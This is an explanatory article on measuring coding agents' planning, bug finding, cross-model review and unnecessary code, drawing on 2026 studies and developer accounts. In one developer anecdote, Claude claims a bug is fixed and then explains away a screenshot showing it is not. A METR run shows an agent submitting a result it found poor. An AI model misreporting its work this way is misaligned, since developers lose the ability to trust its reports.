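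Repeating runs is another way to trade precision against recall, because on average only 57% of Luna's findings in one run appeared in another. Combining the findings from five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 raised recall from 15.9% to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%. A team can choose how many runs a finding must appear in before a developer sees it, and require fewer for code where a missed bug would do the most damage.

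## Measuring how well agents plan, and whether planners and bug finders differ

Many developers who use both tools say that Claude is the better planner and Codex the better bug finder. Testing this requires scoring both plans and bug reports. Plans are harder to score because two very different plans can lead to equally good patches.

### What a plan contains

A plan is a written proposal for a change. It lists the files the agent will edit, the order of the edits, any constraints, and the checks that will show whether the change worked. A plan for the Django username bug could be one sentence: "Replace `$` with `\Z` in both patterns in `validators.py`, leave the allowed characters unchanged, and test a name that ends in a line break."

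Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub projects for plans saved in the folders that coding tools use. They found 85 plans in ten projects. Of these, 54 set out implementation steps, 46 gave files or locations, 40 covered testing and 21 recorded design constraints or decisions. One project contained 66 of the 85 plans, and one developer committed 64 of those, so the counts mostly describe that developer's plans.

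Plan modes separate planning from editing. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and answers questions but changes nothing. The developer can edit the plan, and the agent starts coding once the developer approves it. Anthropic recommends plan mode for changes to several files, unfamiliar code or an uncertain approach, and advises skipping it if the developer could describe the diff in one sentence. A harness can also enforce the separation through its tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planning subagent that has only read-only tools, so it can't edit files. Planning and coding can also happen on different machines. OpenAI's *Workflows* suggests planning a refactor locally and then handing the long implementation to Codex in the cloud.

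Approving a plan is useful only if the agent then follows it. *Waypoint* (2026) tested a plan format designed for developers to review and authorise. Agents followed 31 of 33 assessable commitments in these plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the agent's ordinary plans. In one session with an ordinary plan, the code passed every valid test for the ticket, but the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes and the code failed type checking. Hidden tests alone would have missed that failure. The numbers are small, and an agent that follows one commitment in a plan is probably more likely to follow the others.

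### Grading the written plan

The simplest measure is a checklist. *RigorBench* (2026) checks whether the agent wrote a plan before coding, rates on a four-point scale how finely the plan divides the work, and compares the plan with what the agent did. None of this tests whether the plan is right. An agent could plan to fix only the ASCII username check, break that into small steps, follow them exactly and score full marks while the Unicode check is still faulty.

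A task-specific checklist, like the ones Fullscript uses, would catch this by requiring both checks. But it might penalise a good approach that its author didn't think of.

Following a plan is also different from having a good one. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to the structure of its own plan in only 25.4% of SWE-bench tasks. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 attempts by four older or smaller models in the SWE-agent harness. The standard plan given to the agent was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan, and repeating it every five steps helped.

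GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely on tasks it failed than on tasks it solved, though the difference wasn't significant. It often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs, which lowered its compliance score but did no harm. It solved some bugs only without the plan, because with the plan it wrote a bad reproduction test and kept trying to make it pass.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than none, but part of their evidence is weak. When they removed the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 of 497 attempts, which looks more like a formatting failure than bad planning.

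### Testing whether the agent understands the code

An agent can't plan a change well if it misunderstands the system. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) tests this understanding with 124 questions about real repositories. Forty-four concern architecture and design, 37 ask for the root cause of a behaviour, and the rest cover getting to know the code, security and library use. The agent usually has to run the software as well as read its code.

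Each answer must pass all of its yes-or-no checks, which average 10.5 per answer. In one task, the agent had to explain why some email replies reached the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, reproduced the fault and traced four replies through the system, but it failed because it never tried an address that matched no contact. Requiring every check makes sense when every part of the question matters, but it gives no credit for an incomplete answer that would have been enough to plan a fix.

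The leading models scored almost the same. GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 40.8% of the questions, and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 40.3%. When both ran in mini-SWE-agent, which removes the difference between harnesses, they scored 36.3% and 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers, and a separate check found that its verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders.

Answering from the source code without running the software accounted for 46% of the Claude models' failed checks. This could matter when an agent plans a change to a system whose behaviour is hard to work out from the code, but the benchmark only checks the agent's answers and doesn't test whether it would then choose a sensible change.

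### Giving one model's plan to another

A more direct test is to have one model write a plan and see how well another model does with it. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and changed only the source of the plan. It tested each Claude planner twice, once letting Claude Code choose models for its internal calls and once forcing it to use the planner throughout.

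| Source of the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0%, 54.2% forced |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8%, 57.8% forced |

The implementer scored 15 points higher with a plan from Sonnet than with no plan, and nearly 10 points higher than with its own plan. Both gaps are far larger than rerun noise would normally produce. Sonnet's plans beat Opus's by only 2 to 4 points, which could easily be chance. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may be more explicit and therefore easier for a small model to follow.

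They attribute the whole gain to the quality of the plan, but a plan for a bug fix can contain most of the fix. The planner had up to 500 turns to explore the code before the implementer's 100 turns began. If it tells the implementer to replace `$` with `\Z` in two places, it has already found the bug and left little to do. Some plans may also contain remembered fixes, since OpenAI found that Opus 4.5 could recall parts of this benchmark. The experiment shows that a strong model's plan helps a weak implementer, but it doesn't separate planning from bug finding.

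A test with only one implementer can't show whether the same plans would help a different model. A crossed design can, because it pairs every planner with every implementer. Researchers can then measure the effect of the plan by holding the implementer fixed, and the effect of the implementer by holding the plans fixed. The design also shows whether particular pairings do unusually well, for example because a model works best from its own plans.

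*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to two sets of self-contained Python problems. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and every implementer received the same three. These are the average percentages of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems that the paper's strongest group of models solved.

| Implementer | No plan | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's plan | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
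|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 53.9 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best plans for all three implementers. Switching planners changed the average score by up to 15 points, while switching implementers changed it by about 5. Models did not generally score higher with their own plans than with other models' plans, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored more than 8 points lower with its own plan than with no plan.

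The pattern held for most of the other models. In nine of ten comparisons, spanning five groups and two benchmarks, one planner was best for every implementer. Good plans also helped much smaller models, raising Qwen3-4B's score from 24.6% without a plan to 50.1% with one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

These are programming puzzles, where the hard part is often choosing the algorithm, so the plan contains most of the solution. The planner never had to find the right files in a large codebase or follow a team's conventions. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' optional thinking modes, which developers often leave on. Their experiment had no Claude planner, and the one by Thangarajah and colleagues had no GPT planner, so neither experiment shows which company's models plan better.

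### When an agent keeps to a bad plan

An agent also has to notice when its plan isn't working. In one run that METR examined, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan to find a solution and realised only at the fourth step that the result was poor. It submitted the result anyway instead of trying another approach. METR speculates that the model may be reluctant to uncheck completed items.

One run shows that this can happen, but not how often. METR found the run while reading transcripts chosen because Claude Code or Codex had done much worse on those tasks than METR's own harnesses, so failures were more likely to turn up than successes. Overall, Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, which suggests that any harm from over-commitment was rare or offset by other benefits.

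The observation also can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. Claude Code's prompts tell the model to use to-do lists on long tasks, and the list may have made it more likely to finish. Fan and colleagues found that a planning tool led two larger models to make fewer checks after an edit, which would fit that explanation. A team could test this by running the same model with and without the to-do list on tasks where the obvious first approach fails, and counting how often it switches to another approach.

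### Where the claim about Claude and Codex comes from

Most of the claim's support comes from developers' accounts of their own work. In *When the Codex review catches blocking issues the Claude review missed* (May 2026), a developer at the software-testing company mabl describes its two automatic reviewers. Claude reviews pull requests by default, and anyone can also request a Codex review. Codex regularly found serious problems that Claude had missed. The post gives no model versions.

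The developer asks whether Codex is better or whether any second review would have found more, and says it is too early to know. The pattern may also arise because people probably request the optional review for changes that worry them, which are more likely to contain serious bugs. A second reviewer's finds are also easy to notice, while nobody sees what Codex would have missed if it had gone first.

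*Using Claude Code and Codex Together* (2026), published in March on Daniel Vaughan's site, describes a developer who spent hours on a dark-mode bug with Claude Code. Claude said the bug was fixed, then explained away a screenshot showing that it wasn't. Codex CLI wrote browser tests, traced the cause through the logs and fixed the bug in 20 minutes. The account doesn't include model versions. Codex also started with a clear description of the bug, which may have been easier to write after hours of failed attempts.

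*Cross-Model Claude Code + Codex Workflow* follows the usual division of work. Opus 4.6 interviews the developer and writes a phased plan, then GPT-5.4 checks the plan against the codebase. The workflow tells developers how to combine the tools, but it isn't evidence that the models do better in these roles than they would with the roles swapped.

Tom's Guide's *Claude Code vs ChatGPT Codex* (2026) reached a different view of bug finding early in the year. Its reviewer gave Claude Code and GPT-5.3 Codex a short script with three planted faults and judged Claude "much more intuitive" at finding them. Codex added a useful input check that Claude had left out, and the reviewer declared no winner for that round. The article doesn't give the version of Claude. A test on one short script can't settle the question, but it is no weaker as evidence than the single account of a dark-mode bug.

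### What would show that the models specialise

Specialisation would mean that Claude beats GPT on planning tasks and GPT beats Claude on bug-finding tasks. If Claude led by 10 points on planning and 2 on bug finding, it would be the better choice for both. Looking only at which model leads on each kind of task also avoids having to compare a point on a planning test with a point on a bug-finding test.

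Both models should run in the same harness, since Claude Code and Codex come with different planning and review instructions. The planning and bug-finding tasks should also come from the same repositories. Across SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 in Codex led Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on Python tasks, 51.6% to 45.0%, but trailed on C and C++, 17.5% to 24.1%. If the planning tasks came mostly from C projects and the bugs mostly from Python ones, a difference caused by language could make one model look better at planning and the other at finding bugs.

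Finally, both leads have to be larger than the differences between reruns of the same agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting each 10-point lead, a team would need about 200 tasks of each kind, and its chance of detecting both would still be only about 64%.

No experiment described here meets this standard. The closest to a planning test with both companies' models in one harness is SWE Atlas's set of codebase questions, on which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 tied. On bug finding, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied on the vulnerability benchmark. In CRBugBench's shared harness, Opus 5 had higher recall than GPT-5.6 Sol, the opposite of what the popular claim predicts.

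Siegel reports that Claude Opus improved from about 17% to 49% on a subset of the SWE Atlas questions in eight months, a far larger change than any gap between the two companies' best models. An impression formed with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may therefore be wrong for their successors. Nobody has run a test large enough to rule out modest specialisation, but I wouldn't divide work between the models based on the current evidence.

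### Having one model check another's work

Using two models can be worthwhile even if neither is a specialist. Two reviewers that each find 60% of the bugs could together find from 60% to 100% of them, depending on how many bugs both miss. Models from different companies may miss different bugs. But a second run of the same model also finds new bugs, so the fair comparison is between two different models and two runs of one model.

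*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem. Then either the other model or a second call to the same model reviewed the solution and returned a final version. The reviewer couldn't run the code. The table shows how many of the 116 problems passed.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
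|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Much of the benefit for GPT-5.5's drafts came from having a second pass, regardless of which model did it. Claude's review added 21 solved problems and GPT-5.5's review of its own work added 15, a difference that could be chance. This partly answers mabl's question, although with the roles reversed.

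When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had worked, in one case by replacing a correct method with a faulty rewrite. Claude working alone did at least as well as any reviewed combination, and at $0.23 a problem it cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5's draft.

The design may exaggerate both effects. The reviewer always had to submit a complete program, which made unnecessary rewrites more likely, and it had no tests to check whether a change broke something. At least one of the fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading GPT-5.5's answer, so part of the gap between the two writers may come from formatting rather than programming. Xiang and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to bugs in large repositories.

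Even so, they support having the reviewer report problems and leaving the original agent to test each one before editing the code. Anthropic recommends a reviewer with a fresh context that sees the diff and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the code. A new session of the same model provides this without a second subscription. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the prompt should limit it to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

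Mistakes in a plan are easy to correct during review because nobody has written any code yet. In the workflow with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the reviewer can add phases but never rewrites the original ones. This protects a good plan from a bad rewrite, but the plan can only grow. Liu and colleagues found that even relevant extra steps could lower the success rate when they didn't fit the way a model normally worked. A reviewer should therefore be able to recommend removing a step.

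The evidence is stronger for having a strong model plan and a cheaper one write the code. Weaker implementers made large gains in both plan-swapping experiments. This pairing saves money only if the total bill is lower than the cost of having the strong model do the whole task, and that depends on how much exploring the planner does.

A team that wants to know whether Codex adds anything to its Claude reviews can review each of 50 recent pull requests twice with Claude and once with Codex, using the same instructions each time. It can then compare the confirmed bugs and wrong comments from the two Claude reviews with those from one Claude review plus the Codex review. This would help separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of reviewing twice, although 50 pull requests will reveal only a large difference.

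## How much unnecessary code agents write

Developers who use coding agents often complain that the code works but is far too long. In January 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published notes on his experience with agents. According to The Decoder, he wrote that models bloat abstractions, leave dead code behind and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he asks. He still called the switch to agents a "net huge improvement" and found it hard to imagine going back to coding by hand.

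In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (2026), Erik Doernenburg, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes asking agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, his Mac app that shows the status of software builds. Access tokens are optional in requests to GitLab, but the agent wrote functions that always required one, so calls without a token didn't compile. When Doernenburg pasted in the error message, the agent passed an empty string in place of the missing token, a workaround that every call to these functions would have needed. The better fix was to mark the token as optional by adding a single `?` to the function's declaration.

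Agents also proposed a cache that the app didn't need and wrote complicated logic for a problem that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. In several places, they rebuilt web addresses from scratch although the app already had functions for this.

Doernenburg calls this an anecdote. The empty string came from Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the Windsurf editor, and he got better but still not high-quality code from Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Developers are also more likely to write about a bloated patch than about one of the right size, so we can't tell from complaints how common the problem is.

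### Kinds of unnecessary code

In the Django username bug, the fix for each of the two faulty checks is one line:

```python
regex = r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z"
```

Here is an invented, over-built fix for the same check, which would reject the same bad names:

```python
regex = r"^[\w.@+-]+$"
reject_line_break = True

def __call__(self, value):
    if value is None:
        raise ValidationError("A username is required.")
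    if not isinstance(value, str):
        value = str(value)
    if self.reject_line_break and self._ends_in_line_break(value):
        raise ValidationError("A username can't end in a line break.")
    super().__call__(value)

def _ends_in_line_break(self, value):
    return value.endswith("\n")
```

The second version contains three common kinds of unnecessary code, and an agent could easily add two more:

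- Needless abstraction: the helper function wraps a single short expression that the code uses once.
- Defensive checks: the first two `if` statements handle missing values and numbers, which the bug report never mentions.
- Unrequested features: the setting `reject_line_break` lets developers turn the fix off.
- Rewrites of working code: the agent might replace the whole pattern with a loop that inspects each character.
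- Extra tests and documents: the patch might also come with a new test file, long comments and a page of documentation.

Wang and colleagues, whose position paper argues that coding-agent research neglects users, measured how often such patterns occur. They selected successful agent patches on SWE-bench Verified that were longer than the human fix, and asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 why each was longer. The models could give more than one cause per patch.

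| Cause | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Verbose code that does the same thing in more lines | About 60% |
| Scope creep, or changes beyond the request | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive comments and documentation | 20–30% |
| Needless abstraction or configuration | About 10% |

By this count, most of the extra length comes from wordy code and extra changes, and elaborate architecture is fairly rare. But both judges were told to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, and to choose at least one cause. A patch that was longer because it handled a case the human had missed would still have counted as bloated. So the shares are more useful for comparing the causes than for estimating how many patches have a real problem.

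### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest measure is the length of the agent's patch divided by the length of the human one. Wang and colleagues compare the two patches by number of characters, after removing new files, test changes and anything that isn't Python. For every model, more than 15% of successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human patch.

The ratio of an agent's line count to a developer's doesn't show whether the extra lines are useful, and the result depends on how researchers average it. Suppose an agent writes 10 lines where a developer wrote 2, and 60 lines where a developer wrote 100. The agent wrote less code in total, 70 lines to the developer's 102, but the average of the two ratios is (5 + 0.6)/2 = 2.8, which suggests severe bloat. Averaging ratios gives great weight to tiny fixes, where a few extra lines can multiply the length several times.

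A second measure uses bugs with a known minimal fix. Researchers put a small bug into working code and ask a model to repair it, so the minimal fix is to undo the change. The edit distance between two versions is the smallest number of code tokens (names, operators and punctuation marks) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, divide this number by the length of the longer version and calculate:

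excess edit distance = distance from buggy code to model's repair − distance from buggy code to minimal fix

If a function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one, the minimal distance is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes the same fix but also adds 50 tokens, the distance is 51/150, or 0.34, which exceeds the minimal distance by 0.33. An excess of 0 means the model's repair was as small as the minimal fix.

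This works only when researchers know the minimal fix, which they rarely do for real bugs. It also penalises sound repairs that differ from that fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan gave 100 repairs with a high excess to an inspector who didn't know which model had written them. The inspector judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear.

The third measure, added cognitive complexity, is how much harder the code is to follow than the minimal fix. A program adds points for each branch or loop, with more for nested ones, and subtracts the minimal fix's score. The over-built username check would gain points for its three `if` statements, but fifty lines of unrequested plotting code with no branches or loops would gain none. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures wordiness and complexity separately because code can become much longer without becoming more complex, and a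 few functions can become more complex while the total length barely changes.

Zhu, Lim and Kan showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. The majority chose the repair with the smaller excess edit distance in 94.8% of the decided cases, but chose the one with less added complexity in only 72.7%.

The fourth measure, necessity precision, is the share of blocks in a patch that are needed to pass the task's hidden tests, where a block is a group of neighbouring changed lines. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, remove one block at a time and rerun the tests. A block counts as needed if a test fails without it.

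Suppose an agent adds a `--json` option to a command that prints a report, in a patch with five code blocks:

| Block | Result of removing it | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the `--json` option | The command rejects the option | Yes |
| Passes the option to the report function | The report is still plain text | Yes |
| Adds a parameter to the report function | The call to the function fails | Yes |
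| Converts the report to JSON | The report is still plain text | Yes |
| Returns an empty report if the data is missing | All tests pass | No |

The necessity precision is 4/5, or 80%. The team may still want the fifth block so that the command handles missing data, even though no test covers that case. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the real excess.

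The measure can also make bloated code look necessary. All the new lines in the over-built username fix are adjacent, so they form one block, and the tests fail without it. The fix therefore has a necessity precision of 100%, the same as the one-line version. In a similar case, *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) ran GPT-4o mini in six multi-agent setups. On one task, three setups produced the same two-line function that calls Python's `max`, and the other three produced the same ten-line version with type checks, a guard against empty lists and a loop. The measure would count each version as one needed block.

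Removing blocks one at a time can also overstate how much code is unnecessary. If two checks do the same job, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

### Small repairs with a known fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan built 400 repair tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with tests. They put one or two small bugs into each correct solution, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and kept the tasks whose tests then failed. The functions average about 10 lines, half of the minimal fixes change a single token, and none touches more than two lines.

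In one task, the bug is an off-by-one error in a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that check the input, convert data types, hide missing values and resample a curve. Its patch and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. Among the models that passed this task on all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

The table shows results for some of the models in their reasoning modes, given a plain request to fix the function. The last two columns cover only repairs that passed.

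| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
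| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5's excess is about four times that of Opus 4.7, a difference the pass rates alone would not show. Newer models in a family don't always make smaller edits. OpenAI's models made smaller edits from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7 made slightly larger edits than Opus 4.6.

Zhu, Lim and Kan also classified the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess, from five leading models. Of these, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% reworked how the function processed its data, 35% changed what the function returned or did, and 24% added features such as extra plotting. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to fix a few small errors in code that logged processor use, one record per line. It also changed the output to a single JSON array, which could break any program that reads the log line by line.

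GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, including those for its own repairs. Without its repairs, the share with defensive additions falls to 53% and the share with reworked data processing rises to 70%, but these remain the two most common kinds. The 530 repairs are also extreme cases, making up about 6% of the 8,195 passing repairs in the larger set of tasks used for this analysis. Nearly a third of the 8,195 were no larger than the minimal fix.

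### Successful patches in whole repositories

Goel and colleagues at Microsoft studied agents on larger tasks, analysing 7,660 successful patches by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five languages (separate from the DeepSWE-preview model). The researchers applied the same tests to the developers' own patches.

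On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, with a range from 0.94 to 5.10. Most of the excess is in test files. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so the ratio counts the tests that agents write but not the ones that developers wrote. Outside test files, the median ratio is 1.09. For code alone, leaving out documents, comments and formatting, it is 0.86, slightly less than the developers changed.

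Goel and colleagues also sorted the extra edits by type, counting every test edit and every other block that the hidden tests didn't need. Test edits made up 61%, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%.

On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models did significantly better than the developers and four were about equal. The other three, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, did significantly worse. Models that solve similar numbers of tasks can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded blocks per successful patch, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23.

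These averages give every patch equal weight, and more than half of the agents' patches contain only one code block, which almost always counts as needed. The unneeded share is higher when all blocks are counted together, at 26% for agents (3,987 of about 15,200) and 33% for developers (434 of 1,317). Agents still have a lower share than developers, but by either method a patch with many blocks is likely to contain some that the tests don't require.

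### A stricter check reverses the lead

Hidden tests don't cover everything a good fix does, so some "unneeded" blocks may be important. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the code around each of these blocks, then ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's version.

The scripts showed that 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs similar to those in the bug report. Reviewers therefore can't dismiss most of this code as harmless.

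The stricter check also counts a block as needed if the developer's version behaves like the patch with the block and unlike the patch without it. This applied to 35% of the agents' blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded. For another 45%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had probably made a change nobody asked for.

| What counts as a needed block | Agents | Developers |
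|---|---|---|
| A hidden test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| A test fails, or removing it changes behaviour away from the developer's version | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| A test fails, or removing it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

On the second row, the agents go from leading the developers by 2.3 points to trailing them by 4.5, with 12 models below the developers and none above. But this row favours the developers, because the test for both groups is whether their code behaves like the developers' code, so any developer block with a visible effect passes automatically. On the third row, which favours neither group, the agents are slightly ahead again.

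The three results are consistent if agents write little inert code but make more unrequested changes to behaviour. Those changes aren't necessarily mistakes, because the developer may never have considered how the program should handle, say, empty input. Goel and colleagues haven't yet carried out their plan to have people judge 80 of the blocks, so nobody knows how many a reviewer would remove.

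### Longer tasks

DeepSWE tasks ask for new features, and a typical patch has about six times as many blocks as one on SWE-bench Verified. Here, code makes up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. On average, 79.7% of agents' code blocks were needed, about the same as the developers' 78.5%. Two models were significantly worse than the developers, and none was significantly better. Goel and colleagues did not run the stricter check on these patches.

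| Author of the patch | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified: code needed | DeepSWE: tasks solved | DeepSWE: code needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 67.3% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 91.2% | 49.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 88.9% | 67.3% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 78.9% | 68.1% | 73.0% |
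| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 92.2% | 41.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 88.7% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 92.8% | 37.2% | 84.0% |
| Developers | n/a | 86.4% | n/a | 78.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solves is almost unrelated to how much of its code is needed (rank correlation −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1). On DeepSWE the correlation is −0.59, so models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code.

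Goel and colleagues checked whether stronger models look worse only because they solve harder tasks, which need larger patches. When they compared each model with the average of all models on the same task, the correlation weakened only to −0.52. The pattern also generally holds within the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, so it isn't just a difference between companies. The effect is modest, since the models' adjusted scores all lie within 5 points of the average. Kimi K3 solves two-thirds of the tasks and still writes less unneeded code than most models.

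### Where the unneeded code comes from

Goel and colleagues tested whether unneeded code is left over from debugging, such as print statements and abandoned experiments. They replayed each agent's work and traced every block of code to the step that last changed it. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the purpose of most steps, and a second model agreed with 84% of a sample of its labels.

On SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks in their first fix and 11% while revising it. Only 154 blocks, about 4%, came from exploring the code or reproducing the bug. Code from revisions was slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first fix (29% against 25%). The results on DeepSWE were similar.

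Agents have also written most of the unneeded code by the time their own tests first pass, so it doesn't come mainly from polishing a finished solution. In the `--json` example, the agent would have written the check for missing data along with the new option, treating the check as part of a proper solution.

Switching harnesses made little difference to the share of code that was needed. Goel and colleagues compared patches for the same tasks from Copilot CLI, Claude Code, Codex CLI and two other Copilot products, and the share changed by less than 2 percentage points in each comparison. In the multi-agent experiment with `max`, the effect was much larger, and some setups produced over 50% more lines than others. But that experiment used the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on short puzzles, and its measure was the number of lines, which can grow without changing the share that is needed.

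### Whether the added tests are useful

About four in five agent patches on SWE-bench Verified edit a test file. The benchmark discards those edits before it runs the hidden tests, so they can't affect the result, but a team might want them.

Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small bugs into the agents' code across 271 tasks and checked which tests caught them. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. The agents' new or strengthened tests also caught some bugs that the hidden tests missed, about 5% of the total. Given these results, it would be a mistake to count all added tests as bloat.

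The tests are better at detecting later damage than at confirming that the original fix is right. In 52% of the patches with tests, the agent wrote all the tests after the last needed change to the code. Only 8.7% had a test that was recorded failing before the fix and passing afterwards. A test written to match finished code can preserve mistakes and unnecessary code. In patches that contained both tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded part, so a developer who deletes that code would have to change those tests too.

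How often an agent edits tests depends heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its successful patches, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. Comparing total patch length would make Sonnet look much tidier, although some teams would prefer to have Astra's tests.

### How both findings can be true

Zhu, Lim and Kan found that most models change far more than a small repair needs, while Goel and colleagues found that agents write about as much unneeded code as developers. The first study compares models' changes with the smallest possible fix, often a single token. The second compares agents' code with developers' code, which also includes code that the tests don't require. On SWE-bench Pro, only about half of the developers' code blocks were needed to pass the hidden tests, so an agent can easily exceed the minimum without writing more than a developer would.

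The studies also measure unnecessary code differently. If GPT-5.4's 60 added lines formed one block that included the fix, they would raise its excess edit distance but leave its necessity precision at 100%. The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference in results, because the median agent on SWE-bench Verified also changed fewer lines of code than the developers.

The setting probably matters too. Zhu, Lim and Kan gave each model a short function and asked for a repaired version in a single reply, which makes it easy to rewrite the whole function. An agent in Copilot CLI usually edits selected lines of a much larger file. No model appears in both studies, and most of those in the second are newer, so some of the difference may be due to better models. Running the newer models on the 400 small repairs, both directly and inside a harness, would help separate the effect of the setting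 from that of the models.

The average ratios that Wang and colleagues report are also compatible with the 0.86 for code, because their averages give more weight to tiny fixes and their character counts include comments.

### Do stronger models write more bloated code?

The blog post *Stronger Models, More Bloated Code* popularised the claim that stronger models write more bloated code. It cites *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026), which it dates to July 2026, although the paper is dated 4 May. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby had five models solve 90 programming-contest problems and used MetaGPT, a multi-agent system, to write whole applications from scratch. They then ran a program that detects code smells, which are structural signs of poor design such as overlong functions and tightly linked modules.

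They conclude that more capable models write more bloated and tightly coupled code, and that the amount of code almost perfectly predicts its structural problems (the blog post gives a correlation of 0.94). In the contest problems, for example, the large Qwen3-Coder 480B tended to put complex logic into overlong functions.

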